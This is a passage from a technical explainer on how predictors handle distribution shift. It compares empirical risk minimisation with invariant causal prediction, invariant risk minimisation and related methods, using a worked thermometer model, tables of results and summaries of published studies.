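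Their linear example works in the same way. It resembles the thermometer model, but the noise in the target always has variance 1, while the variance of the noise in the spurious feature differs between environments. With variances of 1, 2 and 3, the pooled weight on the spurious feature is $1/(1+2) = 0.33$. With thirty environments whose variances run from 1 to 30, it is $1/(1+15.5) = 0.06$. A single environment with a variance of 15.5 would also give 0.06. Collecting data from varied places can still help ERM a great deal, because the correlation is then more likely to fail in some of them.

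### Which premises the evidence touches

The results bear on different steps of the four-premise argument.

| Evidence | Premise affected | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| DomainBed | 3 and 4 | Most of its new environments change how pictures look more than how features go with labels |
| Nastl and Hardt | 4 | Non-causal features gained more than they cost in all 16 tasks |
| Machlanski and colleagues | 3 | The features that changed most were often the supposed causes |
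| Accuracy on the line | 4 | On average, the shift cost less than the features gained |
| OODSelect | 4 | The average can hide cases where the cost was larger |
| Zheng and Teng | 2 and 3 | A weaker correlation in the pool leaves the spurious feature with less to add |

None of this refutes premise 1 or premise 2. Nastl and Hardt's results even fit premise 2 well, because extra features improved prediction whether or not they were causes.

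Reddy and colleagues' explanation affects the conclusion instead. Even if all four premises are true of some feature, ERM loses only to a predictor whose features keep the same relation to the target. If a hidden cause shifts, the data may contain no such features. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024), in *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations*, similarly distinguish causal structures where ERM already finds a stable representation from those where it doesn't. Someone choosing a method needs to know which structure produced the data, and they can't infer this from high accuracy on a benchmark with a rising line.

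## What can be learned from keeping environments separate

In the thermometer model, the best weight on $X_2$ is 0.909 in one training environment and 0.952 in the other. This difference is a sign that the weight may change again in a third environment, but it can't be seen in the pooled rule, which has a single weight.

Seeing the difference doesn't take much data. With about 270 examples from each environment, it would already be twice its standard error.

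### Testing sets of inputs

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this comparison into a way of finding causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), works as follows in the linear case:

1. Take a set of inputs and regress the target on them.
2. Test whether the coefficients and the distribution of the errors are the same in every environment.
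3. Repeat this for every possible set of inputs, including the empty set.
4. Return only the inputs that belong to every set that passed.

If nothing has interfered with the target itself, it depends on its direct causes in the same way in every environment, so the full set of those causes should pass the test. Every input the method returns is then a direct cause, unless the test wrongly rejected the full set, and the user can choose how often that happens. The user doesn't need to know what changed between environments. If nothing changed, the empty set also passes, and the method returns no causes.

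Peters and colleagues give an example from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied more when experimenters had disabled other genes, so the empty set of predictors failed the invariance test. With a second gene's activity as a predictor, the difference was no longer significant.

A variant of the thermometer model shows why the last step is needed. Suppose the heater settings have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the draught noise $N_Y$ has a variance of 10 in both.

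| Inputs | Coefficients in the two environments | Error variance | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 20 and 30 | No |
| $X_1$ | 1 and 1 | 10 and 10 | Yes |
| $X_2$ | 0.952 and 0.968 | 0.952 and 0.968 | No |
| Both | (0.091, 0.909) twice | 0.909 and 0.909 | Yes |

The regression on both inputs passes even though it relies heavily on the thermometer, because none of these environments changes the link between $Y$ and $X_2$. ICP returns only $X_1$, the input that both passing sets share.

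ICP fails in the original model, where the draught noise changes too. The errors of the causal rule have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so $X_1$ fails the test, as do the other three sets. ICP is also impractical for problems with many inputs, since even thirty inputs have over a billion subsets. It is poorly suited to photographs because a single pixel is unlikely to be a cause of the target.

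If an invariant set has been found, though, predicting from it gives the lowest worst-case error over all distributions that preserve the target's relation to the set, as Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018) prove in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*. They also compare average errors in an example where the unstable input is $\gamma Y$ plus noise, with $\gamma$ drawn afresh for each environment. If $\gamma$ averages zero, the invariant rule has a lower average error in new environments than the pooled rule. If $\gamma$ has some other average, this holds only when $\gamma$ varies enough.

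Both results assume that the invariance still holds in the new environment. Training data can't confirm this, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues doubt that anyone can prove anything useful about new environments without an assumption like this.

### The IRM objective and its penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM for inputs such as pixels, where choosing a subset of the inputs makes little sense. They split the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which computes features from the input, and a final rule $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. The combination is an invariant predictor if, in every environment, $w$ has the lowest risk of all rules using those features. Under squared error, this means that the average target given the features is the same in every environment where those feature values occur. The noise around that average may differ between environments, so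 the causal rule is an invariant predictor in the original thermometer model.

IRM chooses the invariant predictor with the lowest total risk:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\; \sum_{e} R_e(w \circ \Phi) \qquad \text{where, for every } e, \quad R_e(w \circ \Phi) = \min_{u}\, R_e(u \circ \Phi)$$

Each constraint contains a minimisation of its own, over every possible final rule $u$, which makes the problem hard to solve. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraints with a penalty:

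$$\min_{\Phi}\; \sum_e \Big[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\| \nabla_{w \,|\, w=1}\, R_e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

- $\Phi$ is now the whole predictor, and $R_e(\Phi)$ is its risk in environment $e$. If $\lambda = 0$, only these risks remain, and the method is ERM with equal weight on each environment.
- $w$ is a single number that multiplies every prediction. Training keeps it fixed at 1.
- The gradient is the rate at which the risk in environment $e$ would change if $w$ moved away from 1. It is zero if making all the predictions slightly larger or smaller wouldn't help there.
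- $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the risk.

For linear predictors with a convex loss, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a single number per environment is enough to test a predictor. A weight vector $v$ can be written as a linear representation followed by a linear rule that is optimal in every environment exactly when $v^\top \nabla R_e(v) = 0$ in each.

### Two environments in the thermometer model

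Take a linear rule with weights $a_1$ and $a_2$, and multiply its predictions by $w$. The risk stops changing at $w = 1$ if the average squared prediction equals the average product of the prediction and the target. In the thermometer model, these averages are

$$\sigma^2(a_1 + a_2)^2 + \sigma^2 a_2^2 + a_2^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sigma^2(a_1 + 2a_2)$$

Setting them equal gives the invariance condition:

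$$\sigma^2\big[(a_1 + a_2)^2 + a_2^2 - a_1 - 2a_2\big] + a_2^2 = 0$$

With one environment, this is a single equation in two unknowns, and its solutions form an ellipse. At $\sigma^2 = 10$, the ellipse passes through both the causal rule, (1, 0), and the least-squares fit to that environment, (0.091, 0.909). The least-squares fit has the lowest risk, so IRM with one environment chooses the same rule as ERM.

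A second environment with a different noise level gives a second equation. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the expression in square brackets must be zero, and then $a_2^2$ must be zero too. With $a_2 = 0$, the equation reduces to $a_1^2 = a_1$, so the only solutions are (0, 0) and (1, 0). IRM then uses the risk term to select (1, 0), the causal rule, which has an average risk of 15 over the two training environments, compared with 30 for always predicting zero.

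This works because the thermometer's coefficient varies in training. In the variant where only the heater settings change, the same calculation leaves four solutions. IRM selects (0.091, 0.909) because it has the lowest risk, whereas ICP returned only $X_1$ from those environments. IRM therefore doesn't remove a non-causal feature if its relation to the target stays the same throughout training.

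The penalty also has to be very large. The pooled rule breaks the invariance condition only slightly, since the best rescaling of its predictions is 0.985 in one environment and 1.008 in the other. Minimising the IRMv1 objective for noise levels of 10 and 20 gives these weights:

| $\lambda$ | Weight on $X_1$ | Weight on $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
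| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Reducing the weight on $X_2$ by a factor of ten requires a penalty about a thousand times larger. If the thermometer can stick at any value, the worst-case risk is still unbounded unless the weight is exactly zero.

### Two remedies that miss the causal rule

Minimising the largest training risk also uses environment labels, but in this model it gives the rule fitted to the noisier environment, as calculated earlier. A common refinement subtracts a baseline from each environment's risk so that a noisy environment doesn't dominate. If the baseline is the variance of the target, the quieter environment determines the maximum, and the weight on $X_2$ falls from 0.952 to 0.909. No choice of baselines reduces this weight further, because the method still amounts to ERM on reweighted environments.

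Another approach looks for features with the same distribution in every environment, on the theory that a predictor can't exploit differences it doesn't see. This discards $X_1$, whose variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. In fact it discards every linear combination of the inputs, because the variance of $a_1X_1 + a_2X_2$ is

$$\sigma^2\big[(a_1+a_2)^2 + a_2^2\big] + a_2^2$$

which depends on $\sigma^2$ unless both weights are zero. A nonlinear feature can do a little better. The sign of $X_1$ has the same distribution everywhere, but it shows only whether the heater is above or below its average setting. For a good prediction, the relation between the heater setting and the temperature has to stay the same, but the mix of heater settings doesn't.

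### How many environments it takes

Two environments are enough for two inputs, but problems with more unstable features need more. For linear regression with $d$ inputs, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if there are roughly $d - r + d/r$ sufficiently different training environments, where $r$ is the number of independent features in the representation. With ten inputs and five independent features, that comes to seven. The formula gives three for the thermometer model with one retained feature, so it can overestimate the number needed.

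Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, derived exactly how many training environments IRM needs in one classification model. Each class in the model has its own average value for the stable features and for $d_e$ unstable ones, and the unstable averages differ between environments. If the observed inputs are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the best stable predictor when there are more than $d_e$ training environments. With $d_e$ or fewer, IRM's solution uses unstable features.

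For example, suppose that the greenness and the brightness of the background are both unstable. In one country they average 3 and 1 for cows, and in another 1 and 3, with the opposite signs for camels and the same variance throughout. Each feature alone is unstable, but their sum averages 4 for cows in both countries. The best weight on the sum is therefore the same in both, and IRM doesn't rule it out. If the averages for cows in a new country are −3 and −1, the sum indicates the wrong animal. A third training country would usually expose the problem, because generally no combination of the two features has the same average in all three.

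A hundred unstable features would require 101 environments, and few datasets have that many. With too few environments, a predictor can ignore the stable features, satisfy IRM's constraints and make fewer training errors than the best stable predictor.

For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features in the region close to the training environments' inputs and follows ERM's rule everywhere else. Hardly any training inputs fall outside this region, so the IRMv1 penalty is tiny and shrinks exponentially as $d_e$ grows. In an environment far from the training ones, nearly every input falls outside the region, and the predictor does no better than ERM. If the unstable correlations reverse strongly enough, it misclassifies about 97.5% or more of cases.

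This proves that the IRMv1 objective can't rule out such a predictor, but not that training would find it. The construction also relies on the environments hardly overlapping, so that a network could identify the environment from the input, whereas the coloured-digit environments overlap.

### The gap between IRM and its practical version

The single multiplier is equivalent to the full constraint for linear predictors, but not in general. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows this with coloured digits reduced to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. Shape matches the label in 90% of cases in every environment. Colour matches it in 80% of cases in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The table gives half the average squared error with unlimited data. "Scalar IRM" is IRM with the single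 multiplier in place of the full constraint, which is equivalent to IRMv1 with an infinite penalty.

| Environment | ERM | IRM | Scalar IRM | Always guessing 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour matches in 80% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Colour matches in 75% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Colour matches in 10% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) learns to ignore colour, but scalar IRM relies on colour even more than empirical risk minimisation (ERM) does. Scalar IRM is slightly too confident when colour and shape agree and not confident enough when they disagree. These mistakes cancel in both training environments, so rescaling all its outputs by the same factor would not improve it in either. Scalar IRM chooses the same predictor however many environments are added, as long as colour disagrees with the label in less than 28% of cases in each.

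All three predictors still classify by shape, so each is 90% accurate in the test environment. The damage is to their predicted probabilities. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on real digits with these proportions, IRMv1 did about as badly as ERM, not worse. With the original Colored MNIST proportions, scalar IRM does find the rule that ignores colour, and networks trained with IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than those trained with ERM.

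Limited data can also make scalar IRM fail. When Kamath and colleagues changed the proportions in a three-environment version by half a percentage point or less, to imitate sampling error, scalar IRM had no useful solution left and predicted zero for everything. The thermometer model is fragile because the ellipses for the two noise levels touch at (1, 0) without crossing. A small error in either ellipse can separate them there, while (0, 0) always remains a solution.

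An infinite penalty can therefore leave a model that makes the same prediction for every input, and a moderate one leaves some weight on the spurious feature. There is no established way to choose the penalty weight $\lambda$ using data from the training environments, where relying on the spurious feature still improves accuracy.

### When the stable features settle the label

Invariance is also too weak a requirement when the stable features determine the label exactly, as an animal's shape might. In the four-point dataset of cows and camels, any classifier that weights shape more heavily than background makes no errors in any environment. It is optimal in every environment, so it satisfies the invariance constraint however many environments are added, even though a stronger background signal could mislead it.

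*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* adds the requirement that the predictor's output carry as little information as possible. If the background matches the shape in 90% of cases, a representation that keeps both features carries 1.47 bits, and one that keeps only shape carries 1 bit. A representation that keeps only the background also carries 1 bit but makes errors. Shape alone is therefore the most compact representation that makes no errors. In practice, the method adds the variance of the predictions to the training loss.

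The bottleneck and the invariance constraint are both necessary. When labels are noisy and colour predicts them better than shape does, a model trained with only the bottleneck may rely on colour, which the invariance constraint rules out. The theory also assumes that the stable features take only values that occurred in training. If the training examples leave a gap between the classes and animals in a new environment fall in that gap, no algorithm can guarantee the right labels, because many boundaries fit the training data equally well.

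The linear unit tests of Aubin and colleagues cover several of these cases. One test enlarges the thermometer model, one models the cows and camels problem with a very faint animal signal, and one has a stable boundary with a small margin alongside unstable boundaries with large ones. Each has a second version that mixes all the inputs. In the original study, none of the three specialised methods passed all six tests. IRMv1 performed close to the reference model only on the enlarged thermometer problem and its mixed version. In the quietest environment its error was 0.20, about an eighth of ERM's.

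A rerun in the bottleneck study gives these results for the unmixed versions. The first row is squared error, and the others are error rates in per cent.

| Test | Environments | ERM | IRM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM with bottleneck | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged thermometer | 3 | 13.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 11.7 | 10.4 |
| Cows and camels | 3 | 42 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cows and camels | 6 | 37 | 46 | 2 | 43 | 0 |
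| Small stable margin | 3 | 48 | 48 | 49 | 48 | 1 |
| Small stable margin | 6 | 33 | 14 | 26 | 19 | 1 |

The small-margin test has five unstable features, and IRM does much better with six environments than with three, as Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold predicts. The bottleneck solves the cows-and-camels test, where invariance doesn't help. Combining IRM with the bottleneck works with three environments but mostly fails with six, even though the theory recommends it for both kinds of problem. Better tuning might fix this, but someone with a new dataset would face the same difficulty.

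### Several kinds of shortcut in text

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tests whether it matters how a shortcut arises. The study created a shortcut in each of three types of text (book reviews, news articles and film descriptions) in three ways: as an effect of the label, through a hidden common cause, and through selection of the examples. The shortcut's strength differed between two training environments, and its correlation with the label reversed in the test environment.

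IRMv1 was more accurate than ERM on the reversed data in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training data, it was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate. Even a small difference between the training environments produced a gain on the reversed data, and larger differences generally produced larger gains. According to the study, IRM should behave like ERM when the environments do not differ, as it does in the thermometer model with one environment.

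Another test was to predict people's professions from real biographies. The experimenters chose the examples so that a person's gender matched the typical gender of the profession in 99% of cases in one environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the link for testing. Accuracy averaged 43% with ERM and 79% with IRMv1 over ten pairs of professions. IRMv1's advantage was greater for similar professions, such as physician and nurse, where the biographies give fewer clues apart from gender.

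IRM did much better here than it has on real tabular and image data, probably in large part because of how the environments were designed. The experimenters knew what the shortcut was and divided the data so that its strength varied. The study cites earlier work on sentence pairs, in which IRM helped little when the environments were genres of text but helped more when researchers built them to differ in a known bias. For both methods, the experimenters also trained only a final linear layer on fixed features, so the results may not carry over to a language model whose weights are all trained.

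### A few labelled cases from the new environment

All these methods use no data from the new environment, but often someone can label a few cases from the new hospital or country. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study how much knowledge of invariance helps in that case in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*

One example is predicting skin cancer from its causes and symptoms in a new group of patients. One symptom's relation to the disease has changed in this group, and a second symptom's may have. A model that uses only the causes is safe, but adding the second symptom would improve it if that symptom's relation to the disease is the same as before. A modeller can train both models on the plentiful old data and use the few new cases to choose between them.

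For linear regression, the number of new cases this takes is proportional to

$$\frac{\ln(\text{number of candidates})}{\Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in risk between the best candidate and any other. Kostin and colleagues prove that a procedure which repeatedly discards candidates achieves this, provided that the old data are plentiful and the inputs haven't shifted too far. They also prove that no method can do substantially better. Simply picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new cases may take a number proportional to $1/\Delta^2$. For $\Delta = 0.01$, the two rates differ by a factor of about a hundred.

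When a feature's behaviour changes a lot, the candidates' risks differ widely, so causal knowledge is most useful after a large shift. If the thermometer is in the wrong building, a few measured temperatures would usually be enough to show that the causal rule is better than the pooled one. This approach also avoids a weakness of ICP, which in practice often returns no inputs. When the environments aren't varied enough to identify the causes, a collection of candidate sets can still contain a good one.

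### Sparsity instead of environments

Extra information could also come from sources other than environment labels. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) starts from a much simpler puzzle. Suppose that the top-left pixel is red in every training picture of a cat or dog. A network could learn to tell cats from dogs, or it could learn a rule that does the same when the pixel is red and swaps the answers otherwise. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, but nobody expects a network to swap its answers when the pixel is yellow.

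Their explanation is that the swapping rule depends on an extra feature. A rule is $k$-sparse if it uses at most $k$ of the $n$ available features. If the true rule is $k$-sparse, then with high probability every $k$-sparse rule that fits all the training examples has an error of at most $\epsilon$, once the number of examples reaches about

$$\frac{d + k \ln n}{\epsilon}$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is a bound on the VC dimension of the rules once the $k$ features are fixed. Going from a thousand features to a million only doubles the $k \ln n$ term.

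The guarantee extends to any new environment in which the features used by the true rule and the learned rule have the same joint distribution as in training, even if all the other features change completely. Aaronson and colleagues need only one training environment, but they also need a set of meaningful features and a learner that prefers rules using few of them. For data without obvious features, they prove a similar result for rules that depend on only a few directions in the input space.

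Sparsity helps with cows and camels if shape is a single feature that determines the label. A rule that uses only the background is just as sparse, but a few cows on sand rule it out. Sparsity doesn't help with the coloured digits, because colour alone is as sparse as shape alone and makes fewer training errors. The condition on the new environment also fails, since colour and shape agree in 67.5% of the training pictures but only 30% of the test pictures.

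The large learning rates that Barsbey and colleagues studied in 2025 also work without environment labels, but they too depend on the training data containing enough cases where the stable feature predicts better. When the spurious feature predicts better in the pooled data, as colour does for these digits, the difference between the environments shows that it is unstable.
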